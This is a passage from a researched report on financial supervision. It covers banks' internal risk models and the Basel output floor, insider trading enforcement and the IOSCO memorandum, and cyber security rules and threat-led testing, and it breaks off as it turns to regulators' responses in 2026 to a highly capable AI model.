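The interest rates are the most damaging figure. Banks charged more on the loans that they reported as safer, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew about the risk. (The register does not record interest rates. The researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.)

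Banks' underestimates of default risk were concentrated in new loans. In 2009, estimated default rates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new method. A supervisor would probably have noticed such a change. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than other banks did.

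Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and there are more innocent explanations for the shortfall. A recession can make any model look optimistic, but the shortfall appeared in all five years, including the recovery. Each company may also have borrowed from whichever bank rated it most favourably, which would fill the register with optimistic estimates even if every bank was honest. They cannot rule this out, but these loans had higher interest rates, and a bank that honestly thought a borrower was safe would presumably have charged less.

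Annual validation did not catch the problem because supervisors had hundreds of models to check, looked at them one at a time and could not see the interest rates. A portfolio of 200 loans from the safest group should have about one default every eight years on the banks' estimates, but would have about one a year at the actual rate. One default in one year is very weak evidence about a model, so the pattern became clear only when researchers pooled the loans of all 45 banks.

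### Trading losses on the wrong days

Trading risk should be easier to police because results arrive daily. Banks measure it with value at risk, usually defined as the loss a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors count the days when a bank loses more than that. Under the Basel rules of the time, a bank with more than four such days in a year faced a higher capital charge.

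Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from figures that 16 large American, Canadian and European banks published between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from an accurate model, but the rate varied widely over time. It was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, so the models were far too optimistic during the financial crisis, when supervisors most needed them.

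When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, meaning days when its losses exceeded its reported value at risk. This estimate compares each bank with its own average and allows for events that affected all the banks in a given quarter. The number of breaches should not depend on how much capital a bank has, because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher value at risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100.

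Begley and colleagues used the jump in scrutiny at the fifth breach to test whether the banks that lost capital in the crisis simply had bad models. A bank with four breaches in the past year has a strong reason to avoid another, whereas a bank with five already faces much of the added scrutiny. Banks just above that threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. This fits the incentive explanation, but only if banks with five breaches do not generally have much worse models than banks with four.

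The penalty may also have been too small. The capital charge was three times the reported value at risk over ten days, rising to four times for a bank with ten or more breaches in a year. A bank that reported €10 million when its true figure was €15 million would need €30 million of capital instead of €45 million. If its supervisor noticed and applied the highest multiplier, the charge would rise to €40 million, still less than if the bank had reported honestly. The bank would lose its advantage only if the supervisor also made it correct the model.

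The evidence on trading is mixed. Sizova found that banks were slightly more likely to report switching to a model that raised their capital requirement, although those models then performed worse.

### One portfolio, seventeen answers

Banks' capital requirements can also differ widely without any bank trying to save capital. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that when 17 banks from nine countries ran their trading models on the same invented portfolios in June 2013, the capital requirement for the broadest portfolio ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. National supervisors apply different multipliers to the models' results, but the range stayed the same when the committee set every multiplier to three. The committee excluded results from any model that lacked a supervisor's approval.

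Most of the variation came from modelling choices that the Basel rules allowed. When the committee removed differences in three of these choices, including how many years of market data a bank used, the variation in value at risk fell by about a third. The committee did not try to decide which answer was right, and it warned that invented portfolios show only how far results could differ. It also considered some variety desirable, because the financial system could become less stable if every bank modelled risk the same way.

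The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) gave a more favorable assessment of the models. It covered lending by 35 large banks to households and small firms. Averaged across the banks, predicted default rates were reasonably close to actual ones. Individual banks' predictions were much further off, partly because of local conditions, and a bank whose estimates are far too low can put its depositors at risk even when the average is about right. Some of the estimates that banks fed into their models had no empirical support, and some banks had justified estimates for one type of lending with data from an unrelated type.

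### The case for keeping the models

Internal models were a response to a flaw in Basel I, which required the same capital for a loan to a sound company as for a loan to a shaky one. A bank could therefore earn more interest on the same capital by choosing the shaky one. Internal models can remove that incentive. In Germany, the banks that adopted them expanded lending most to the companies they rated safest, as the reform intended.

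Defenders also argue that the approval process forces banks to collect better data and build stronger risk departments. The German evidence is consistent with this. Approved models were better than those still awaiting approval at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not. However, banks had to seek approval for their best models first, so the difference may only reflect that order.

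A model can also rank borrowers correctly but get the level of risk wrong. If it put every borrower in the right order but estimated each one's risk at half its true level, it would score perfectly on a test of ranking and leave the bank with too little capital. The German banks could therefore have had capable risk departments and still have held less capital than the rules intended.

The rule was meant to make banking safer, but it also helped the largest banks grow by making their capital cheaper. The 45 banks with models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks without them, most of which were too small to afford the new method. Behn and colleagues do not calculate whether the extra lending was worth the extra risk, though it may have been for some borrowers. Together, the studies are stronger evidence against letting a bank's own estimate determine its capital than against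 using models at all.

### A floor under the results

The committee settled on roughly that compromise in 2017. It kept internal models for much of banks' lending and trading, removed them for operational risk, and set stricter minimum values for default estimates. It also added the output floor, which limits how much capital a bank can save by using models. According to the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank must now work out its risk-weighted assets twice and use the larger figure:

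Risk-weighted assets = the higher of (a) the result with the bank's models and (b) 72.5% × the result with the standard methods

In the Basel Committee's example, a bank calculates risk-weighted assets of 76 with its own models and 140 with the standard methods. The bank must use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, so its total rises from 76 to 101.5. If these figures are in billions of euros, its minimum capital at 8% rises from €6.08 billion to €8.12 billion.

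The second calculation excludes the bank's internal models for credit and market risk. The 2013 exercise showed why this matters. An existing floor for some complex trading positions was based on a measure that used banks' own default estimates, and that measure varied more from bank to bank than any of the models the floor was supposed to restrain.

A bank that has hit the output floor can't reduce its capital requirement by lowering its risk estimates further. Making safer loans doesn't reduce the requirement either, unless the standard risk weights recognise the difference, so some of the old problem with Basel I returns. Banks still above the floor can keep reducing their requirements with optimistic estimates until they reach it. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reported that the Basel Committee expected the floor to determine the requirement for almost a quarter of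 banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

Adoption of the final Basel III standards is incomplete. In May 2025 about 70% of the committee's member jurisdictions had implemented them or were about to, according to A&O Shearman. Eurofi (2026), a European financial think tank, notes that Britain published its final rules in January 2026. Britain will not apply the floor in full until 2030, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

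In March 2026, US agencies proposed rules that have no general 72.5% floor but would remove most internal models for credit and operational risk, keeping them mainly for trading. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) therefore argues that the proposal gives the EU no precedent for weakening its own floor. On lending, the American approach leaves banks less discretion over their capital than the floor does, and Basel allows it because countries may choose not to use internal models at all.

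Nobody yet knows how well the floor works. According to its *RCAP Thematic assessments*, the Basel Committee wants countries to implement the reforms fully before it reassesses how consistently banks calculate their risk.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

On paper, the rules for internal models pass all four parts of the substance test. Defaults are a measurable outcome, a supervisor approves each model, the result changes how much capital the bank must hold, and the rules apply to the bank that makes the loans. The estimates were still too low where banks profited from low estimates. Supervisors could learn from documentation and validation how a bank had arrived at an estimate, but the bank itself produced it.

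More inspection may help. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that even models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too.

A firm that rates the risk of its own AI system has a similar incentive to rate it too low if a low rating spares it a review or lets it launch sooner. The rating can be too low even when the paperwork is complete. The banking studies suggest that supervisors should look hardest at new systems and at firms that are short of money. Supervisors should also compare the rating with what the firm does when its own money is at stake, as the researchers did with interest rates.

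Banks sometimes have better incentives. A bank whose fraud-detection system misses fraud usually bears some of the loss, so it has its own reasons to want the system tested honestly.

The bigger difference is that many harms from AI are not counted the way loan defaults are. Banks and supervisors have a workable definition of default, and the German register recorded who had defaulted, so researchers could compare a predicted default rate of 1.8% with an actual rate of 2.6%. A customer who gets misleading advice from a chatbot may never find out, and people disagree about when a lending model treats a group unfairly. Copying the output floor would also be difficult, because there is no standard calculation of AI risk to take 72.5% of.

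## Insider trading law and the IOSCO cooperation agreement

Insider trading means buying or selling shares using important information that the public does not have. For example, a director might learn that a rival will bid for the company, buy shares before the announcement and sell them afterwards. Most countries with a stock market ban this. Two economists recorded the dates of the insider trading law and the first prosecution in every country that had a stock market in the late 1990s. Nobody has compiled the dates when countries first enforced bank capital rules.

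### From one country to 87

The United States banned most insider trading in 1934, Britain in 1980 and Germany only in 1994, according to The Economist's *The cost of inequity* (2000). For *The World Price of Insider Trading*, Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002) wrote to the supervisors and stock exchanges of 103 countries to ask when their country had first banned insider trading and when, if ever, it had first prosecuted someone for it, successfully or not. Collecting the answers took a year and as many as five reminders.

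| Group | Countries with a stock market | With a law | With a prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Emerging markets | 81 | 65 | 20 |
| All | 103 | 87 | 38 |

Before 1990, only 34 countries had a law and nine had prosecuted anyone.

According to the survey, Canada became the second country to ban insider trading, 32 years after the United States. Half of the 103 countries had a law by 1992, 58 years after the American one. When the survey ended in 1999, fewer than half had prosecuted anyone. The dates of the laws overstate the delay, because many of these countries had no stock exchange until late in the century. Estonia, for example, opened its exchange and passed its ban in 1996.

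Countries took very different lengths of time to prosecute anyone under their insider trading laws. Britain, Germany and Taiwan each brought a case about a year after passing the law, while Sweden took 19 years, Malaysia 23 and the United States 27. Mexico had banned insider trading in 1975 and still had not prosecuted anyone. Clear drafting did not help much. *When No Law is Better than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) points out that the American rule does not contain the phrase "insider trading". Pakistan's rule is unambiguous, but Pakistan had not enforced it by the end of 1998.

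Some countries had to ban insider trading. A European Community directive passed in November 1989 required every member to do so, and seven of the twelve members passed their first ban between 1990 and 1994. Those were only seven of the 53 new laws in the 1990s. Elsewhere the World Bank, the IMF and IOSCO were advising countries to adopt securities laws, but nobody has measured how many adopted a ban because of that advice.

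### What the first prosecution was worth

Bhattacharya and Daouk studied whether these laws lowered companies' cost of equity, the yearly return that shareholders demand for holding a company's shares. A company selling $100 million of new shares has to offer the prospect of $20 million a year if shareholders demand 20%, but only $13 million if they demand 13%. Investors who suspect that they are trading against insiders will probably demand a higher return. But some economists argued that a ban leaves outsiders with less reliable share prices, because insiders' trades bring information into those prices.

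Nobody can observe the cost of equity directly, so the researchers estimated it in four ways. The simplest used average share returns before and after each event. The most elaborate first removed the part of each country's monthly return that risk could explain, using data for 55 countries from 1969 to 1998:

Return above the safe rate = a + φ · (price of world risk × covariance with the world market) + (1 − φ) · (price of local risk × the market's own variance) + e

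Here a is a constant, and φ (phi) runs from 0 for a closed market to 1 for a fully open one. The researchers calculated φ from each country's foreign trade as a share of its economy. Investors in a closed market worry about how much local shares swing, while those in an open market can spread their money across countries and so worry only about swings that coincide with the world's. The remainder, e, is the return that risk does not explain. After a country's first prosecution, e was about 0.56 percentage points a month lower, or roughly 7 points a year, after allowing for currency risk, trading volume and when the country opened its market to foreigners.

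The other two methods used dividends and bankers' ratings of each country's credit. The dividend method adds the expected dividend, as a share of the price, to the growth rate of dividends. The ratings method relied on an earlier estimate of how much a better rating lowers the return that investors demand.

| Method | Change in the cost of equity after the first prosecution, percentage points a year | Significant in a stricter test? |
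|---|---|---|
| Average share returns | −7 | No |
| Returns after removing risk | −7 | Yes |
| Dividends | −6 | No |
| Credit ratings | −0.3 | Yes |

Stock markets tend to rise and fall together, so 55 countries provide less independent evidence than 55 unrelated markets would. The stricter test allows for this. The researchers blame the failure of the dividend result on gaps in the data.

The law alone made no detectable difference by any of the four methods after controlling for the opening to foreigners. Trading volume relative to the size of the market did rise after the law, however, though by less than after the first prosecution. The equation did not allow for any general growth in trading over those decades, so part of each increase may be unrelated to insider trading.

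Most of the countries were emerging markets, where shares had returned between 18% and 28% a year, and the effect came mainly from them. This makes a fall of 7 points after one court case more plausible. The estimates still range from 0.3 to 7 points, and the direction of the effect is more believable than any of these numbers.

### Did the prosecutions cause the fall?

The researchers were reluctant to conclude that prosecuting insider trading had lowered the cost of equity. A government may start prosecuting because the cost of equity has become unusually high, in which case it might have fallen anyway. They were also suspicious of their finding that credit ratings improved. An insider trading case has no obvious bearing on whether a country repays its debts, so the improvement suggests that something else was making the country more attractive to investors at about the same time.

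Past share returns are also an awkward measure. If investors accept a lower future return, they bid up share prices, so measured returns rise before they fall. The first prosecution is a crude measure of enforcement, because a supervisor that settles cases out of court, or watches trading so closely that nobody dares to cheat, would count as not enforcing the law.

In the 2009 paper, Bhattacharya and Daouk tried to address reverse causation by treating both the law and its enforcement as responses to the past cost of equity, corruption and the quality of the courts and civil service. Enforcement was still associated with a lower cost of equity. More surprisingly, they found that the cost of equity rose in emerging markets after a country passed a ban and did not enforce it, while in developed countries it did not change significantly.

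These invented numbers illustrate their explanation. Two traders earn 3 each if neither uses inside information and 1 each if both do. If only one uses it, that trader earns 4 and the other earns 0. Without a law, both use it and earn 1. If a law exists but nobody enforces it, a trader who obeys out of principle falls from 1 to 0, while the other rises from 1 to 4. With fewer insiders competing for the profits, those who remain also have more reason to look for better secrets, which makes trading worse for everyone else.

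This result is less certain than the one about prosecutions. It held when the researchers compared countries by corruption or barriers to foreign capital instead of by whether their markets were developed or emerging. It disappeared when they used the share of foreign investors, the legal protection of small shareholders or the level of trust, perhaps because data on the last two were limited. Their method also cannot rule out the effect of an unmeasured reform made at the same time. The paper gives reason to doubt that an unused law is at worst harmless, but it doesn't show that poor countries should avoid such laws.

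Researchers disagree about whether prosecution is what matters. *A Comparative Empirical Investigation of Agency and Market Theories of Insider Trading* (Beny, 2004) found that stricter laws and stricter enforcement both generally went with more accurate share prices and more liquid markets, where investors can trade easily without moving the price. Bhattacharya and Daouk summarise other work with more mixed results. Bris found that insider trading became more common and more profitable after enforcement began, although harsher laws deterred it. In a broader study of securities law, La Porta and two co-authors found that mandatory disclosure and private lawsuits helped markets, but enforcement by public authorities had little effect.

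### Who adopts and who enforces

Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, used data on 116 countries from 1977 to 2006 to ask whether supervisors' connections with each other explained the adoption and enforcement of insider trading bans. They found that countries with direct ties to powerful regulators, such as the SEC, were more likely to adopt a ban, and that members of IOSCO were more likely to enforce one once they had it.

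This differs from the Basel II results, in which membership of supervisors' networks predicted adoption itself. IOSCO may have helped by giving its members practical advice on investigations and contacts in other countries. But an authority that already intended to prosecute also had more reason to join, and a correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Getting evidence from another country

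An insider who trades through a foreign bank is hard to catch. A supervisor has no right to demand records held in another country, and for a long time it could expect little help from the authorities there. Bank secrecy laws might forbid them to help. They might also refuse because the conduct was legal in their own country, or because they had no interest in the case.

The SEC began to deal with this one country at a time, through memoranda of understanding, which are legally non-binding written promises to cooperate. The first was with Switzerland. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?*, Swiss banks would ask clients to consent in advance to releasing certain information if the SEC requested it, which left bank secrecy formally intact. Britain wanted a memorandum more than the SEC did, and within days of signing, British officials received documents about insider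 trading by the chief executive of Guinness. As it signed more agreements, the SEC found that it lacked the power to give other countries everything they might ask for.

IOSCO's multilateral memorandum of 2002 replaced this patchwork of memoranda with one set of terms. Heads of state pushed for it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they wanted to trace terrorist money (Silvers, 2021, *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?*). It is no more binding than the earlier memoranda, but an authority has to prove that it can meet the terms before signing.

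If the SEC notices that somebody used a bank in another signatory country to buy a large block of shares two days before a takeover, it can ask the supervisor there who was behind the trade. That supervisor must be able to obtain the bank's and broker's records and the name of the account's real owner, and send them to the SEC. Domestic secrecy laws must not prevent this, according to UNSW's *Nine Securities Regulators Join IOSCO's Fight Against Cross Border Market Misconduct*. Silvers (2018) notes in *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes* that the supervisor also may not refuse because the trade would have been legal at home or because it has no case of its own.

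A team from IOSCO reviews each applicant's legal powers and its competence to use them. Applicants with sophisticated or simple markets can fail, often because an old law bars them from sharing information with foreigners. IOSCO listed applicants that passed in Appendix A of the memorandum, as full signatories, and those that first had to change their law in Appendix B. South Korea and Uruguay spent time on Appendix B before they qualified, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight*.

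Supervisors that had not signed the agreement came under increasing pressure to do so. In May 2012 IOSCO adopted a resolution that Zagaris (2012) calls carrot-and-stick in *IOSCO Marks 10th Anniversary of Multilateral MOU by Carrot and Stick Approach*. By September 2013 it had agreed to gradually reduce non-signatories' influence over its main decisions, according to CMS's *IOSCO* (2013). A securities supervisor now has to sign before it can become an ordinary member. Some countries added their own penalties. India let foreigners invest in its shares and mutual funds only if they lived in a signatory country or one that had a separate memorandum with India, according to Markets Media's *Iosco tightens cross border cooperation*.

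The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by 2022, according to an IOSCO statement in Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. IOSCO counted 131 in its priorities for 2026, and Belize joined in May 2026. Each new signatory is linked to all the others, so the 116 countries that had joined by January 2020 formed 6,670 pairs. Separate agreements would have required a negotiation for each pair.

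Supervisors also use the agreement, making 56 requests under it in 2003, 520 in 2006, more than 1,600 in 2010 and 5,532 in 2021. These figures do not measure how many requests led to a conviction, but they are better evidence of cooperation in practice than a list of signatories.

In 2017 IOSCO approved a stronger version, the enhanced memorandum, which has spread more slowly. Its signatories can also share auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, compel people to attend interviews, and advise each other on freezing assets, according to the Hong Kong SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*. By May 2025 it had 30 signatories, including three that joined that month, as Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025) reported. Many supervisors presumably lack these powers and would need their legislatures to grant them. Austin (2016) argued that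 enforcement had fallen behind cross-border trading and that IOSCO should coordinate it more actively.

Insurance supervisors built a similar arrangement, which also requires a review of applicants before they sign. It has 91 signatories, according to the IAIS. They represent fewer than half of the jurisdictions the association covers but account for more than three-quarters of the world's premiums.

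### What joining changed

Silvers examined SEC actions against foreign companies listed in the United States. When a company's home country joined the multilateral memorandum, the SEC became much more likely to take action against the company. The earlier two-country memoranda had made no discernible difference. After their home countries joined, the companies also published more reliable accounts, with fewer signs that managers were manipulating earnings and quicker recognition of losses.

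Both kinds of memorandum were voluntary promises to do roughly the same thing. Silvers attributes the contrast between them to the network, which gives each authority stronger reasons to cooperate than a deal with a single partner does. The entry review may matter just as much. An authority cannot legally keep a promise to hand over bank records if its country's law forbids it, and IOSCO made applicants change such laws before admitting them.

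Investors seem to have responded to the memorandum. In the 2021 study, Silvers compared cross-border shareholdings between pairs of countries from 2001 to 2017 and found that a link through the memorandum was associated with 11% more investment. Over three-quarters of the increase came in the year the link formed.

The comparison is fairly demanding. Suppose investors in country A hold shares in B and C, and the memorandum links A with B this year but not yet with C. Silvers tested whether A's investment in B then grew faster than both A's investment in C and the investment in B from countries without a link to it. A general reform in B that attracted all foreigners equally could not produce this result, but a separate deal that A and B signed at about the time they were linked could. Silvers accepts that he can't entirely rule out such explanations, though they would have to match the dates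 of thousands of links. The enforcement study is easier to doubt because every case in it involves the SEC, so there is no second partner for comparison.

A third study, *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020), looked at investment funds and found that after a country signed the agreement, foreign investment in its companies with a US listing rose by $110 billion relative to its other companies. Funds outside the United States increased their investment in such shares by about 7%, and American funds by only 2%, according to Chicago Booth Review's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit* (2018). Long-term investors responded more than twice as strongly as short-term ones.

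These companies were already subject to American securities law before their home countries signed. The memorandum's main effect was to help the SEC obtain the evidence it needed to apply existing rules, and it did not require countries to make their securities rules alike. In this case, supervisors got results more by copying each other's powers of investigation than by copying the prohibitions.

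The memorandum also does well on the substance test, unlike an insider trading ban that has never been used, which has no consequences for anyone. A supervisor that requests records can tell whether they arrive. Other supervisors review each applicant, and an authority that fails the review loses influence. The memorandum also applies to the foreign supervisor, whose help the investigation depends on.

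### The same directive in different countries

The strongest evidence about the text of rules comes from Europe, where many countries adopted the same rules at slightly different times. In the 2000s the EU passed one directive against market abuse, which includes insider trading and price manipulation, and another on what listed companies must disclose. Zhang (2019) writes in *The Myth about Public vs Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* that the first directive followed British practice. Every member state already had some rules on both subjects, so the directives mostly tightened them.

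National parliaments wrote the directives into law at different speeds, for reasons that had little to do with the state of their stock markets. In *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016) used those differences to separate the effect of the rules from other events in Europe. Shares became significantly easier to trade after a country adopted the directives. The improvement was larger in countries that implemented them strictly and in those that already had a record of strict securities regulation.

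In their 2014 working paper, Christensen and colleagues concluded that countries grew further apart as they harmonised their rules. Supervisors that were already strict got more out of the new rules, even though countries with weak rules had more to gain from a strong directive. All the countries had adopted the same text, so the text cannot explain the difference, and a researcher who compared only the wording would have recorded complete convergence.

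## Cyber security guidance for financial firms

Financial supervisors have copied each other's written expectations for how firms should organise their cyber defences. A smaller group has also copied a type of test in which hired specialists attack a bank's live systems. The written expectations spread faster, but the tests reveal much more about whether a bank is secure.

### From a voluntary framework to a rule with fines

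Much of the wording comes from outside finance. In February 2014 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework that divided cyber security into five tasks: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In June 2016 IOSCO and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a committee of central banks, issued guidance for payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories. They arranged most of it under governance, identification, protection, detection, and response and recovery. They also repeated from their 2012 principles that these institutions should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption.

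The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors followed in October 2016 with eight short, non-binding "fundamental elements", such as monitoring, recovery and information sharing. Earlier that year thieves had stolen $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh through fraudulent payment messages. The theft probably made the subject more urgent for the G7, but it can't have prompted the CPMI-IOSCO guidance, because the two committees had already published a draft in November 2015.

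New York went further and made a binding rule. Its Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-licensed banks and insurers, proposed Part 500 in September 2016 and brought it into force on 1 March 2017. Firms must appoint a head of information security, test their systems, report serious incidents within 72 hours and certify each year that they comply. The department brought its first charges under the rule in July 2020, 40 months after it took effect. The case, against the title insurer First American, ended in 2023 with a $1 million settlement.

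Insurance supervisors in other states copied the rule quickly. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), to which all state insurance supervisors belong, adopted a model law on data security in October 2017, less than eight months after Part 500 took effect. Under a drafting note that names the New York rule, an insurer complying with that rule should also count as complying with the model law. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices data security at many non-bank lenders, also said it had based its proposed rule mainly on the New York rule and the NAIC model.

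Supervisors agreed on the text of the model law within months, and most of the delay in adopting it came from state legislatures, which had to vote on it. South Carolina enacted the law in May 2018, but it took until about 2024 for roughly half of the states to have a version. The US Treasury had tried to hurry the states in 2017 by recommending that Congress impose a uniform rule if they had not produced one within five years. When the five years ended, fewer than half of the states had a version, and Congress did not act.

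The FSB's *Stocktake of Publicly Released Cybersecurity Regulations, Guidance and Supervisory Practices* (2017) found that all 25 FSB member jurisdictions had published rules or guidance on cyber security in finance by October 2017. All of them said they had drawn on a small body of existing national and international texts, and 72% planned to issue further rules or guidance. The stocktake does not report whether firms had become harder to break into.

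Firms face consequences for failing to comply with Part 500, but at first the main check was their own certification that they complied. The department tightened this in 2023 by requiring independent audits at the largest firms, although a firm's internal auditors may do them if they are free from management's influence.

### How a threat-led test works

The Bank of England launched CBEST, the first scheme of this kind for banks, in June 2014. Other authorities adopted their own versions over the following decade.

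| Year | Place | Scheme | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Britain | CBEST | Important firms, at their supervisor's request |
| 2016 | Hong Kong | iCAST | Banks with more than low cyber risk |
| 2016 | Netherlands | TIBER-NL | Volunteers among the most important institutions |
| 2018 | EU | TIBER-EU | Each country decides whether to adopt it |
| 2018 | Singapore | Guidelines from the bankers' association | Banks that choose to follow them |
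| 2020 | Australia | CORIE | Firms chosen by the financial regulators |
| 2023 | Canada | I-CRT | The largest banks and insurers |
| 2025 | EU | DORA | Firms that authorities select, by law |

The European Central Bank (ECB) built TIBER-EU on the British and Dutch schemes. Testers also helped to spread the practice. CREST, the British industry body that certified testers for CBEST, offered qualifications that Hong Kong accepted. International banks had reason to welcome similar schemes, since a bank with branches in five countries would prefer one test that all five accept to five separate ones. The ECB designed TIBER-EU so that authorities in different countries could accept the same test.

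Suppose a supervisor selects a bank for a test. The bank first forms a control team of a few people who know about the test, but does not tell the security staff who defend it every day. The control team and the supervisor's test manager agree on which services matter most, such as the system that sends large payments.

An outside company then writes a threat report on who would plausibly attack this bank and what they would want. The testers turn the report into scenarios and carry them out on the bank's live systems, under limits agreed beforehand. The control team can stop the testers if they endanger customers' payments. It can also help them past an obstacle if they get stuck, so that the systems behind a strong outer defence still get tested. Under the EU rules, the live testing lasts at least 12 weeks.

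After the test, the testers report how far they got. The defenders, who now learn about the test, report what they noticed and when. The two sides then go through the attack together. The bank writes a repair plan that lists the cause of each weakness, the planned fix and who is responsible, and its supervisor monitors the repairs.

A questionnaire might ask the same bank whether it monitors its payment system around the clock. The bank could truthfully answer yes, because it has bought the software and staffs the desk. But a test might find that the monitoring does not work, because the testers reached the payment system and stayed there for 11 days while the alerts went to a mailbox nobody read.

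The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has legally required this kind of test since 17 January 2025 for firms that national authorities select. These firms must be tested at least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval, and each test must cover several or all of their critical functions on live systems. The largest banks must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff for two tests out of three, but the threat report must always come from an outside provider. A test can also include suppliers that support a critical function.

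Tests like CBEST became compulsory across the EU more than ten years after CBEST began. Supervisors could start such tests without new legislation, but requiring them across the EU took a statute, which the European Commission proposed in September 2020.

Threat-led testing does well on the substance test. People outside the bank's security team establish whether the testers reached the payment system, which is a matter of fact, and the supervisor can insist on repairs. But these tests usually have no pass mark. At the end of a European test, the authority attests that the firm ran the test properly, not that the firm is secure. A test also covers only a few scenarios over a few months, while the bank may change its software every day.

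### What is known about the results

Test reports are confidential because a list of a bank's weaknesses would help criminals, so supervisors publish only summaries. The Bank of England and other British supervisors have described recurring weaknesses in CBEST tests, including systems that firms had not updated or configured securely, staff with more access than they needed, and monitoring that did not detect the testers. These mostly basic failings appeared at large firms that had been filling in security questionnaires for years. The firms tested differ from year to year, so the repetition does not show that individual firms fail to improve.

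The two-hour target is one of the few expectations that can be compared with what institutions could do. In November 2022, more than six years after the guidance, CPMI and IOSCO published an assessment of 37 payment systems, clearing houses and similar institutions in 29 jurisdictions, based on the institutions' own answers. They called it a serious concern that a small number did not fully meet the expectation to have plans to recover from a cyber attack within two hours. Other institutions had plans that fell short in extreme scenarios, or did not test enough.

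Nobody appears to have published a study showing that threat-led testing, Part 500 or the international guidance has reduced successful attacks. Supervisors choose the most important firms for testing, and those firms probably attract the most attackers, so a simple comparison could make testing look harmful. Firms also have reasons to keep break-ins secret. The nearest evidence is indirect. *The drivers of cyber risk* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) found that financial firms suffered more attacks than firms in other sectors but lower average costs, and attributed the lower costs to heavier spending on security. Supervision may explain some of that spending, but banks may also spend more because they hold money that attackers want.

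American states adopted the insurance model law at different times, so researchers could use the differences in timing to do a better study of insurers. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used this method on state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%.

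### Many forms for one attack

Supervisors who draw on the same few sources can still create much extra work, because each one rewords the questions. In the late 2010s American industry groups complained that large banks' security teams spent around 40% of their time on compliance. That figure comes from firms with an interest in lighter rules, but the requirements did overlap. In 2018 an industry coalition published a common questionnaire, now run by the Cyber Risk Institute, that condensed more than 2,300 regulatory provisions into 277 statements. A bank can answer it once and show each supervisor which of that supervisor's requirements the answers meet.

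Incident reports are harder to combine because the deadlines differ. These are the limits that applied in 2025 to a serious incident.

| Authority | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | 1 hour after discovery |
| EU, under DORA | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Canada's bank supervisor | 24 hours |
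| US federal bank supervisors | 36 hours after determining that the incident is serious enough |
| New York, under Part 500 | 72 hours |
| Australia's bank and insurance supervisor | 72 hours after becoming aware |

A bank active in all six places would have to send its first report before it knew much about the attack, then describe the same attack on several other forms while its staff were trying to stop it.

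The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has worked to make cyber incident reporting more consistent across authorities since 2018, when it published a common vocabulary. It made 16 recommendations in April 2023 and finished a common reporting format, known as FIRE, in April 2025. FIRE provides a common set of fields, so a bank can reuse its answers when reporting to different authorities. Authorities may adopt all of it, part of it or none, and they keep their own deadlines and definitions of a serious incident. FIRE is too recent for anyone to have shown how much time it saves.

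### The warnings of 2026

A sudden change in AI then tested how fast supervisors could respond to the same problem, though they had some notice. In October 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors, encouraged countries to monitor AI developments and address the cyber risks AI might create. Six months later the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. The British government said its testers had never assessed a model so capable of cyber attack, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

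American authorities reacted first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest banks to a closed meeting on 7 April, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions, people familiar with the matter said in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

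Elsewhere, supervisors began by asking questions. By mid-April the ECB was gathering information about the model so it could ask banks how prepared they were (Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026)). South Korea's supervisor had met firms' security officials. Around the same time, three European supervisory sources told Reuters that European supervisors were not yet overly concerned.

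Written warnings followed. The table counts the days from the American meeting.

| Date in 2026 | Days | Authority | What it asked of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
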